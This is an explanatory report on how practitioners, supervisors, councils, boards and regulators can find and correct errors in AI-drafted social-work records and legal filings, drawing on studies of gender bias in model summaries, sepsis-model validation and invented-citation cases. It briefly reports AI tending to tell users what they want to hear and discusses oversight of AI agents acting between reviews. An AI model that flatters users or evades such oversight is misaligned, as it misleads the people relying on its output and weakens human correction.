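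She could use the edit history to identify a worker who never changes a word. That would justify a conversation but wouldn't prove neglect. Morgan said Magic Notes adapts to the style of a worker who rewrites drafts inside the tool, so a conscientious worker may need to make fewer changes over time. A worker who pastes the draft into the case system and edits it there might appear to have changed nothing. Once staff know that managers count edits, they can also alter a few words for show.

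AI drafts also make it harder to judge how a practitioner thinks. A new social worker's own notes used to show her supervisor what she had noticed and how she reasoned. Dumfries and Galloway gave its provider 10 or 20 good case notes as examples, so that the tool's drafts would follow the council's best practice. That probably improves the files, but a weak social worker's notes may then look like a strong one's, and her supervisor may have to talk to her to find out how she reasons. In CELCIS's *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026), Caroline Webb, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, passed on a related concern that writing notes encourages deeper thinking.

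### The odds of finding an error

A small sample catches few errors. In the invented council described earlier, social workers leave 9 consequential errors in 1,000 assessments a month. If each of the ten supervisors reads 5 of her team's 100 assessments, chosen at random, together they read 50, or 5 per cent.

The expected number of errors in the sample is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. Each error has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all nine do is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. That leaves about a 37 per cent chance each month that any of the ten supervisors opens a file with a consequential error. An individual supervisor would open such a file about once every 22 months on average.

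The supervisor then has to recognise the error. If supervisors recognised a third of the errors they read, which is a guess, they would together catch fewer than two of the 108 errors a year. The research closest to these tools does not show how often supervisors detect errors. The Allegheny studies measured call workers' decisions, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews could not measure error rates. Haider and colleagues note that both social workers and line managers have to check documents from Magic Notes for accuracy, but 95 per cent of the 119 peer-reviewed articles in their review came from health disciplines.

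Reading more files helps, but it takes a lot of time. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one supervisor opens a faulty file in a given month, each would have to read about 28 of her team's 100 assessments. At 15 minutes per file, that would take each supervisor seven hours, and nearly three-quarters of the errors would still be in files that no supervisor had opened.

Small samples work better for common faults. If a stock phrase appeared in a fifth of all drafts, a supervisor reading five a month would have a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice in the first month and an 83 per cent chance over three months, provided she remembered it. She would probably still miss a slight understatement of women's needs, because individual needs differ and two or three assessments each of women and men are too few to compare.

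A supervisor who wants to prevent serious harm could also search for passages about abuse or self-harm and compare them with the transcripts while those still exist. This would find more dangerous errors per hour than random reading, though it would be a poor way to estimate the overall error rate. Relying on the cases that practitioners choose to bring to supervision would be worse, because they will tend to bring the ones that worry them, and errors they haven't noticed won't worry them.

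### What she can put right

A supervisor who finds an error can return the record, ask the practitioner to speak to the client again, and withhold approval from a care plan based on the mistake. She can look at the same worker's other files and warn the team about a recurring phrase. She usually can't rewrite the template or withdraw the tool, so she has to report a pattern of errors to whoever manages the contract. Her checks may also lead practitioners to read less carefully themselves, because they expect a second reader.

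A supervisor may do more good through her control of workload. Morgan said he had introduced Magic Notes to relieve staff and had decided not to use the time saved to give them more cases. Bruff heard that once social workers had the tool, some junior managers elsewhere set a minimum number of people for each to see in a week. A supervisor who sets such a minimum takes away time her staff need to check drafts, and on the figures above, reading five files a month will not make up for that.

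### The duty to supervise

Lawyers in the United States have a written duty to supervise. The American Bar Association publishes model rules that bind lawyers once their state adopts a version of them. Missouri's version of Rule 5.1, in the state Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), requires partners and others with comparable managerial authority to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the professional rules. It also requires a lawyer with direct supervisory authority over another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them.

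Under paragraph (c) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1*, a supervising lawyer is personally responsible for somebody else's breach if she knows of the conduct while there is still time to avoid or reduce its consequences but fails to take reasonable action. *Rule 5.3* applies the same test to the supervision of paralegals and other non-lawyers. It also makes a lawyer responsible for conduct that she orders or knowingly ratifies.

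If a junior lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, a partner who never opened the brief or heard about the problem would probably not be responsible for his breach under paragraph (c), because she did not know of the conduct. She may still have failed in her own duty to make reasonable efforts, for example if she let new staff use AI without training and never had anyone check a citation. The Association of Corporate Counsel explains that "reasonable" refers to the conduct of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer. Under the official comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, partners may not assume that everyone in the firm will inevitably follow the rules.

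The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on its use. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when using generative AI tools, and staff need training in the tools and their risks.

These duties concern effort rather than results, which is fair to supervisors because nobody can guarantee another person's work. But a firm could train everybody, review a small sample of their work and perhaps satisfy a disciplinary body while catching very few errors. Compliance with the rule is therefore poor evidence that the firm's checks are working.

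In Dumfries and Galloway, by contrast, the managers' check is part of the council's own process. Bruff found that standards and guidance differed between authorities, so another council could require a different check. The lawyers' duty is personal and still applies when a supervisor changes firms, at least within the same state. Social work supervision is stronger in another way, because it includes regular conversations in which the supervisor can point to any sentence in a record and ask "How do you know that?" Rule 5.1 lets each firm decide whether to hold such conversations.

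### Teams, and supervisors who use AI

Research on human oversight has mostly focused on one expert working with one machine. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper, points out that hierarchical teams often make the important decisions in public services, including those on child welfare. It proposes research into how such teams could oversee AI effectively but does not test an answer. Seniority could help or hinder this oversight, because a supervisor might give a junior colleague the confidence to challenge an AI score, or might accept the score herself and discourage the challenge.

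Grimon and Mills's trial, in which at least one supervisor joined each decision, comes closest to testing what supervisors can see and correct. The results were encouraging for teams, but the trial did not separate the supervisor's contribution from everyone else's. The supervisors also took part while the decision was still open, so they were in a much better position than someone who reads a signed record a fortnight later.

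Some supervisors now use AI in supervision itself. In Dumfries and Galloway, a senior social worker and a social worker can talk for an hour while Magic Notes records them and lists the agreed actions. Previously they stopped to write things down, which some staff said took up 30 to 40 per cent of certain complex meetings. The supervisor now has her own AI draft to check. She has one advantage over a practitioner checking a case note, because the other person in the conversation is a colleague who can also read the draft and has reason to notice a missing action.

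Morgan said that the formal supervision template leaves out small talk, such as the weather or the football. That is convenient, but small talk isn't always easy to separate from supervision. If a social worker mentions in passing that she isn't sleeping, her supervisor learns something about her capacity to check drafts, and the tool might leave it out.

Practitioners also use AI to prepare for supervision. Tarsem Singh Cooner, a professor of social work who presented with Webb, said it can help them think through complex cases and organise information. But if AI summarises a record that AI also drafted, an invented detail could reach the supervisor twice, in the file and in the practitioner's account, and the match would look like confirmation.

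Beth Weaver, another speaker at the CELCIS webinar, saw some promise in chatbots because questions from peers help people think critically. But she warned that AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, which is a flaw in anything that takes over part of a supervisor's job. A participant in her pilot study thought newer workers might use AI as "a bit more of a crutch" and would still need supervision to develop a deep understanding.

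Cooner said researchers do not yet know whether supervision influenced by AI leads to better decisions, more ethical practice or better outcomes. But he and Webb think good supervision will have to include conversations about how and when to use AI. A supervisor could start by putting the AI's first draft beside the final record and asking the social worker what she changed and why. The supervisor would find out whether the social worker had read the draft, and the social worker would get some practice in explaining her judgement.

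## What organisational governance can see and correct

A supervisor who compares an AI draft with the final record learns about one social worker. If all ten supervisors in the invented council did this and sent their results to the same person, that person could learn about the tool. Boards, senior managers, and risk, data and audit staff can collect evidence from every team in this way and change the tool for everyone. But they rarely meet clients, and they know only what somebody has decided to collect.

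### Powers from purchase to withdrawal

An organisation has the most freedom before it buys anything. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a British charity, held that summer with suppliers, councils and others. Contributors wanted councils to start from a problem and an intended outcome rather than copy another council's purchase. An intended outcome gives a council something to check later besides whether it bought the planned number of licences. If it buys a note-taker so that social workers can spend longer with clients, it can find out whether they do.

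Suppliers said they help councils write the business case and design the pilot. This is useful to a small council with few technical staff, but it means some of the evidence on whether to buy comes from the seller. Lacey's briefing calls for the same caution because it draws on four discussions with suppliers and is not presented as formal research.

The contract affects what the organisation can find out later. A council may have no right to see first drafts, edit histories or the name of the language model inside the product unless it negotiates for them. The provider might also replace that model, so a council that tested its tool in March could be using a different model by June. A good contract would require the provider to give notice of such changes, let the council test the new version, and keep recordings and transcripts until the council has audited them.

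Configuration includes choosing templates, switching features on or off, and setting the score at which a system raises an alert. Whoever controls the template may be able to remove a stock phrase from a thousand drafts a month, but a badly chosen template would spread a mistake just as widely. Lacey's contributors were particularly concerned about tools that interpret what a person said as well as transcribing it. If the product allows it, a council could switch off the interpretation and keep the transcript.

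Local testing means trying the tool on the organisation's own cases before or after staff start using it. A supplier's test results may come from people with different needs or staff who write different kinds of notes.

Managers also decide how much time staff have for review. If a proper check takes 25 of the 40 minutes that a note-taker saves on each assessment, as in the earlier illustration, a council with 1,000 assessments a month should budget for saving 250 hours, not 667.

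Monitoring continues testing after launch, because models, staff and clients change. Lacey's contributors wanted councils to monitor transcripts and summaries for accuracy, critical omissions, bias and disrespectful language. Transcripts and summaries need separate checks because a tool can transcribe every word correctly and still omit a client's fall from the summary.

An organisation's strongest power is to withdraw a tool, but this gets harder over time. After two years with a note-taker, a council may have fewer staff, some of whom have never written an assessment without it. Managers could make withdrawal easier by deciding in advance what error rate would lead them to suspend the tool, and by having teams practise working without it. They could also withdraw it only from work it does badly, such as meetings with large families.

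### The three lines

Banks and many other organisations use a three-lines model, which divides the checking of risks among three groups of staff. The first line is the operating teams and the managers who run the service. In the council, social workers check their drafts, supervisors read a sample, and the head of adult social care makes sure both have time for this.

Risk and compliance staff, including data protection officers, form the second line. They set rules for using the tool and find out whether the first line's checks work. For example, they might compare 200 signed records with the recordings, or count reported errors separately for men and women.

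Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board or its audit committee and should be independent of the people who run the service or write the rules. An auditor would ask whether the compliance staff compared those 200 records, how they chose them, and what anyone did about the results.

Practitioners and supervisors therefore both belong to the first line, while most organisational governance falls to the other two. The model's weakness is that each line can rely on another's checks. Social workers may assume that compliance staff tested the tool before approving it. The compliance staff may have approved it because social workers review every draft, and the auditor may confirm that a policy requires this review. All three lines would then have acted without anyone comparing a draft with a recording.

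### A bias that no caseload reveals

Pattern errors belong with organisational governance because finding them takes more cases than any practitioner or supervisor sees. One example is the gender bias study that LSE publicised, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). It used short descriptions of care needs from a London council's records about 617 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used a language model to make a copy of each record with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and the care needs stayed the same. He left out records that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

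Four models then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5 from 2019. Each summarised every record at six length settings, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press release gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.) Since the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

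Llama 3 showed no significant differences in its choice of words or themes. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table gives some of the significant differences in Gemma's summaries.

| Word or theme | Times used about women | Times used about men |
|---|---|---|
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
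| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

The word "despite" often appeared in sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her limitations. In one pair, the man's summary described his hospital admission after a fall and his treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records, and found that the models had invented one only 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's summaries therefore differed by gender mainly because they left out women's problems, not because they invented problems for men.

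These differences would be very hard to notice in ordinary work. In Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender, "unable" appeared about 10 times per hundred summaries of men and 7.5 times per hundred summaries of women, or one extra "unable" for every 38 men. A social worker who assesses five men a month would see the extra word about once every eight months, and would have no reason to think it was extra.

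Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care. He tested fairly small models on short records from one council, so his figures may not apply to the tools councils now buy. But he found that two models of the same generation can behave very differently, so councils have good reason to insist on knowing which model they are using.

A council could also run the gender-swap test itself, because Rickman published his code and the test doesn't require agreement on what a perfect summary would say. It wouldn't detect a tool that understated everyone's needs equally. To detect that problem, someone would have to compare the drafts with what people actually said.

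### Counting errors across the council

The invented council's note-taker makes 30 consequential errors in 1,000 drafts a month. Suppose that in one month 10 of the 500 drafts about men (2 per cent) and 20 of the 500 about women (4 per cent) are wrong. The tool might be worse at describing women, or the difference might be due to chance.

A common statistical test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically vary by chance if the true rates were equal. The overall error rate is 3 per cent, so the calculation for one month is:

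Standard error = √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0108

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.0108 ≈ 1.9

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen about one time in twenty if the true rates were equal. One month of data falls just short of this threshold. Two months of data give 20 errors in 1,000 against 40 in 1,000, which lowers the standard error to about 0.0076 and raises z to about 2.6. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred.

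Real counts would vary around the true rates, so even with two months of data, the council would have roughly a one in four chance of getting a result below 1.96 and missing a real difference.

To get these counts, someone has to check every draft against its recording. At 25 minutes each, 2,000 drafts would take 833 hours. The council's supervisors read 50 files a month between them, so they would need 40 months for 2,000, even if they had the recordings.

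An easier method is to ask social workers to log the consequential errors they correct. This would take little extra time, because they are supposed to be checking the drafts anyway. If they catch 70 per cent of the errors about each gender, two months of logs would contain 14 errors about men and 28 about women, and z would be about 2.2. But the counts would be misleading if social workers caught errors about men more easily than errors about women, so the council would still need to compare some signed records with recordings. Councils that use the same version and template could also pool their counts.

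### How often organisations test

American hospitals learned the value of local testing from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model from Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

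They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan's result was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18 per cent of hospital stays and still missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. Doctors might have noticed the many false alarms, but the misses would have been much harder to notice because they produced no alerts.

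The study is old, and its figures are a poor guide to current models. Hospitals have since had good reason to test the models they buy, but many don't. According to the University of Minnesota, a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent tested for bias.

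Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or built their own models. MedTech Dive reports that 79 per cent of hospitals that used models got models from the company that supplied their records software. A poor rural hospital may therefore use the same kind of product as a rich city hospital but have nobody to test it.

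The figures were better in the survey's 2024 round. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 71 per cent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57 per cent had done so for bias. But 21 per cent answered "don't know" about bias, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. Three-quarters said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation, which may mean that several groups check the models carefully, or that each group expects another to do it.

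Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. The questions on local evaluation covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on the same series of surveys. A hospital could answer yes on all three without having checked any of them well.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly to draft notes from conversations with patients. Only 29 per cent of these hospitals had generative tools they had built themselves, compared with 55 per cent of those using predictive AI. If hospitals mainly test what they build, they may test their note-taking tools less than their predictive models, although the evidence linking building to testing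 comes from predictive AI.

The evidence on British councils is more about what they choose to measure. Lacey's contributors said time savings were easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing, fairness or long-term outcomes. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the Ada Lovelace Institute similarly found that evaluations put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people.

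A council can see within weeks that assessments take less time, while the effects of a poor care plan may appear a year later as a hospital admission. This delay is a practical reason to measure time rather than wellbeing, but it doesn't explain why a council would measure only time. Error rates are much easier to measure than wellbeing, and a council that has recordings and drafts could estimate them in the same few weeks.

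### The organisation's interest in the savings

One objection to relying on organisational governance is that the people who judge the tool also want its savings. A director who has promised savings to elected members decides how many drafts to audit, and a finding of bias could mean reassessing hundreds of women. Without lying, the director can influence the result by choosing a small sample, measuring time instead of errors, or ending the pilot while everyone is still enthusiastic. Lacey's contributors worried that pressure for savings would push councils to adopt AI before they had thought through the ethical and legal issues.

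Independent audit and publication can counter this. The Michigan researchers and Rickman both worked with real records and published results that no supplier would have wanted. When one organisation publishes its test, every other customer of the same product can also use the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require transparency reporting, and Ben Green has proposed that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

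This is a good reply, but it depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who sees only finished records cannot identify an invented sentence any better than a supervisor can. The auditor needs recordings, first drafts and permission to publish, and the council has to secure all of these when it negotiates the contract. For the council to be accountable in Bovens's sense, and not just transparent, somebody also has to read the published results and be able to demand a response.

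### Agents that act between reviews

Case-by-case review works best when AI produces a draft that someone reviews before using it. An AI agent instead takes a series of actions with little or no human instruction between them. It might look up a client's record, email a care provider, book a visit and update the file. By the time a social worker reviews the case, the provider may already have acted on the email.

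Checking every action would also take a lot of time. If an agent took 20 actions in each of the council's 1,000 monthly cases, checking each action for one minute would take about 333 hours a month. Many of the checks would find nothing even when the case had gone wrong. For example, if the agent opened the wrong Mrs Khan's record at the start, each later action might look reasonable to someone who saw only the action before it.

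Organisations could review the agent's work as a whole, but public bodies may not be set up to do that. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Specialist units, such as those for data protection and cybersecurity, had considerable authority and could veto projects. But they usually became involved when a project team came to them with something specific, such as a new project or a new type of data. Oversight was not generally continuous after approval. Some interviewees said teams censored themselves or reduced a project's scope before showing it to these units, so even the initial approval could rest on incomplete information.

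An agent can produce events that need attention far more often than a separate unit can meet. Schmitz and colleagues therefore argue that operating departments must take on more of the oversight, while some central control remains. Their evidence is limited because all six officials they interviewed came from a course that the first author coordinated. The interviews also dealt mainly with how agencies govern existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is largely a prediction.

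Managers can specify in advance which actions an AI agent may take alone, and require a person's approval for any that would be hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment. They can keep a log of every action, have staff reconstruct a sample of completed cases from start to finish, and give someone the authority to halt the agent. Schmitz and colleagues add that non-technical staff need controls in the language of their own work. For example, a social worker can judge a log entry that reads "asked the daughter about her mother's savings", but probably not a database entry recording the same action.

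Handing more oversight to operating departments also gives their staff more work. The German officials described colleagues with heavy workloads who already saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as a burden. If a council gives social workers an agent's log to monitor without reducing their caseloads, it moves the problem back to the people with the least time for it.

### What a board can ask

Board members cannot check drafts or logs themselves, so they depend on asking good questions. Pension schemes are a useful model because their trustees are responsible for members' benefits but often outsource the administration. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions in Britain, set out initial expectations for AI in May 2026 in *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026). Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how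 to use AI* (2026) reported that fuller guidance followed on 29 October.

The guidance explains existing duties without creating new ones. Ben Gunnee, a director at the regulator, said that trustees don't need to be AI experts but "must always know where it is used" (Tapper, 2026, *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*).

A November summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026), lists what trustees should be able to say about each significant use of AI, including use by their contractors. The left-hand column below presents that list as questions. The other columns give hypothetical answers that a council's board might get about its note-taker.

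| Question | An answer that tells the board little | An answer the board could use |
|---|---|---|
| What AI do we use, and why? | "A transcription tool, to save time" | The product, model and version, and the outcome it should improve |
| What does it improve, and which decisions may it influence? | "It only writes drafts" | Time saved after checking, and the care decisions that rely on the drafts |
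| What data does it use, and how do we handle them? | "The supplier complies with the law" | Where recordings go, who can open them and when the supplier deletes them |
| Who is accountable, and how do we test it? | "Everyone is responsible for accuracy" | A named director, and error rates for men and women |
| How can a person challenge and override it? | "Staff can edit the draft" | How often staff and clients correct records, and how long it takes |
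| What happens if it fails? | "The supplier has a helpline" | The results of a practice day without the tool |

The regulator also expects trustees to be able to explain individual decisions that AI significantly influenced, including what checks people made and why they accepted or rejected the output. It expects them to test outcomes across groups where relevant. Meeting these expectations would help a council's board find errors in single cases and patterns of error across cases. The guidance makes oversight proportionate to risk, so a board could reasonably ask less about a tool that books meeting rooms.

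But the answers usually come from the managers whose work the board is supposed to check. The guidance says trustees should know when to take outside advice, which helps if they recognise a weak answer. A board without technical knowledge can also ask for an example. The invented council's social workers correct 21 consequential errors a month, so its managers should be able to produce a recent one. If they can't, the board learns that nobody is collecting these errors.

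## What professional regulators can see and correct

A professional regulator can stop a careless social worker from taking a job at another council, because social workers must be on its register to practise anywhere in England. A council's board can't do this, but it can change an AI tool for everyone who uses it. The regulator has almost no power over the tool, and it usually learns of a faulty record only when somebody reports the person who signed it.

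### How professional regulation works

Social Work England, which regulates England's social workers, has four main functions, much like most professional regulators. It keeps a register, and only people on it may use the title "social worker". It sets standards for registered social workers and approves the courses that qualify people to join the register. It also decides, through fitness-to-practise proceedings, whether someone can stay on the register and on what terms.

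Social Work England's standards apply to all social workers in all roles and settings, according to its guidance *Communicating online* (last updated in May 2026). They therefore cover a director who is a registered social worker, even if she never meets a client, but not an unregistered head of digital services who chose the AI note-taker, or the company that made it. One standard requires clear, accurate and up-to-date records that show how the social worker reached her decisions. It applies both to an AI draft she signs and to a note she typed herself.

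The regulator routinely sees little of anyone's daily work. Social workers have to log their continuing professional development, and Social Work England announced in May 2026 that it would review up to 3 per cent of these records for the current year. If it chose 3 per cent at random every year, each social worker could expect a review about once in 33 years. The reviewer would be able to read about any AI course the social worker had logged, but would not see the drafts she had signed.

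### A complaint from referral to outcome

In this invented case, an AI note-taker adds a sentence about suicidal thoughts to Mrs Khan's assessment, and her social worker signs it. Eight months later, Mrs Khan's daughter finds the sentence in the file and complains to Social Work England.

Staff at the regulator first decide whether there are reasonable grounds to investigate. If they think the public is at serious risk, they can seek an interim order restricting the social worker's practice. Investigators then gather evidence for two case examiners, one of whom is a social worker. The examiners ask whether there is a realistic prospect that a panel would find the fitness to practise of the social worker under investigation impaired. They can close the case, send it to a hearing or agree an outcome with her.

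At the hearing, the panel decides whether the alleged events probably happened, whether they amount to misconduct or another legal ground, and whether her fitness to practise is currently impaired. Misconduct has to be serious, so a single careless slip will often fall short of it. In judging her current fitness, the panel also considers whether she has admitted the mistake and changed how she checks drafts. If it finds impairment, it can issue a warning, put conditions on her practice, suspend her for up to three years or remove her from the register.

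| What the panel needs to know | Best evidence | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did Mrs Khan say it? | Recording or transcript | The provider has deleted it |
| Where did the sentence come from? | The AI's first draft | The council never kept a copy |
| Did the social worker check the draft? | Edit history, her own account | She can't remember one draft among dozens |
| Could she have checked it properly? | Caseload, training, council guidance | The council may be reluctant to show that she had no time |

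Under a 90-day retention limit like Dumfries and Galloway's, the transcript would have been deleted about five months before the complaint, so the panel might have to choose between Mrs Khan's memory and the social worker's.

The panel would also find it hard to tell carelessness from bad luck. In the invented council described earlier, 100 social workers let 108 consequential errors into the record each year. If they were all equally careful and the errors fell at random, about 34 would sign none in a year and 29 would sign two or more. A regulator that heard about one of those 29 might think she was unusually careless, unless the council could say how many errors her colleagues had let through. Suspending her would not change the tool's template, and the council would still have to correct Mrs Khan's file.

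Press reports have mentioned disciplinary action against social workers over AI notes. Employers can discipline staff without involving the regulator, so these reports don't show that a fitness-to-practise panel has ruled on an AI draft.

### What Social Work England has learned about AI

A regulator can use research to learn about the ordinary practice that complaints leave out. Social Work England commissioned two pieces of research in 2025, the literature review by Haider and colleagues and a study of current practice. For the study, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, Rothera and Macdonald (2025) collected the views of social workers, employers, educators and AI experts early that year.

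They found that some employers encouraged generative AI and gave guidance on it, some allowed it without guidance, and others banned it from work with clients. Social workers who use it without guidance still have to meet the same professional standards as those who get guidance. Students could get conflicting messages from their university and their placement, and universities often focused more on cheating than on what AI would mean for practice. Awareness that commercial AI models might be biased was low. Practitioners in discussions with Haider and colleagues also felt less able to exercise professional curiosity (the habit of looking beyond what people first tell you) when AI was in use.

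Rothera and Macdonald recommended an early review of the professional standards and a national approach to AI, agreed between government, regulators and professional bodies. Islington Council's procedures for adult social care note that there is no statutory guidance on AI in that field, although professional standards still apply.

Social Work England's public tone has been fairly welcoming. Blackmore (2026), one of its executive directors, wrote in March that it was no surprise to see social workers embrace AI to free up time for relationships. The regulator's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a May summit of around 400 people, including social workers, AI experts and people who have used social work services.

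A revised standard could require social workers to compare an AI draft with their own notes before signing it. That would be easier to enforce than a general duty of accuracy, but it wouldn't give them time to do it. Social Work England's power to approve courses may be more useful, because the regulator could require students to learn to write an assessment alone before they start editing AI drafts. It has an opportunity to do so because consultations on revised education and training standards opened in June 2026, according to its *Latest news* page.

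### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

English lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI when senior High Court judges heard two cases of invented citations in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority had both published warnings in 2023.

Mr Ayinde was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his homelessness case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real dispute about business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him, when the statute only allows it to.

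Haringey's solicitor couldn't find the cases and wrote to the law centre representing Mr Ayinde in February 2025. The law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never got any. In March it sent Haringey a reply that the barrister had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. The solicitor in charge at the law centre had approved the draft, asking only to change "me" and "I" to "we".

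A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay Haringey £2,000 each. The case then went to the High Court's special procedure for enforcing lawyers' duties to the court. The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, either of which would have been contempt of court.

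The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because in a case against her alone it could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. She said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate. The law centre, an overstretched charity, did not normally check barristers' citations. The court referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board and asked it to consider her supervisors' conduct too. It referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, partly over his response to Haringey's letters.

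In the second case, Mr Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and a related company. He did legal research with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor relied on the research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The solicitor reported himself to his regulator, and the court also referred him to it.

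The judges said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators had to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understood and met their duties when using AI. At future such hearings, the court would ask whether leaders had done so. This question is broader than whether a supervisor should have spotted a particular bad brief, and social work regulators could ask a similar one of directors on their register.

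Regulators benefit when a case reaches them through a court, because it can arrive with witness statements and internal emails. The emails in Ayinde cleared a paralegal who had seemed responsible because she sent the March reply, by showing that she had only followed instructions. But some evidence was lost because the barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice. A county court judge had also learned of other fake citations in her work that April, and had accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers instead of referring her. Even in law, what a regulator learns can depend on whether the person who finds an error reports it.

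### Why invented citations come to light

Haringey's solicitor had a good reason to look up the cases cited against his client, and free public databases made it easy. A judge can make the same search. At least two people can therefore check whether a citation is invented, and the opposing lawyer benefits from finding one that is.

Academic publishing shows how much that second reader matters. References in scientific papers are also easy to look up, but there is no opposing side that benefits from exposing a false one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Checks by journals and preprint sites, which share papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

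A false sentence in a care record is hard to expose because it usually describes a private conversation, which no database can confirm. The client could recognise the error but may never read the file. Opponents scrutinise the record only in unusual circumstances, such as when parents' lawyers challenge a social worker's evidence in the family court. A low number of complaints about AI-drafted records would therefore be very weak evidence that the records are accurate.

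Courts may miss subtler errors as well. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors in American cases, of which 53 per cent were invented citations and 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases. Someone has to read the case to catch a misdescription, so their true share may be higher.

### Sanctions in 2026

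Penalties for invented citations vary widely. The table draws on National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. It also uses Vaquill AI (2026), a blog post by a company that sells legal data.

| Case | Outcome | Source |
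|---|---|---|
| Flycatcher, New York | Default judgment against the client, then $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer | National Law Review |
| Lnu, US appeals court | $2,500 each for the lawyers and six months' suspension from that court | Vaquill AI |
| Fletcher, US appeals court | $2,500 | Vaquill AI |
| Ontario lawyer | C$31,150 in costs to the professional regulator | Law Times |
| Florida lawyer with at least 46 invented or false items | Fine and referral to the state bar | Law360 |

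In Flycatcher, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. He then filed more false citations while the court was considering whether to punish him. His client lost the case by default judgment, although the lawyer was the one who had failed to check.

Professional sanctions are less common than the headlines suggest. By Vaquill AI's count in October 2026, 116 of 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main public database recorded one, or about 20 per cent. Of the 587 entries, 466 listed the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". If regulators asked every professional in such a case for the product and version used, they might notice the same tool causing trouble in several organisations, which no single employer could see.

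### Does discipline deter careless use?

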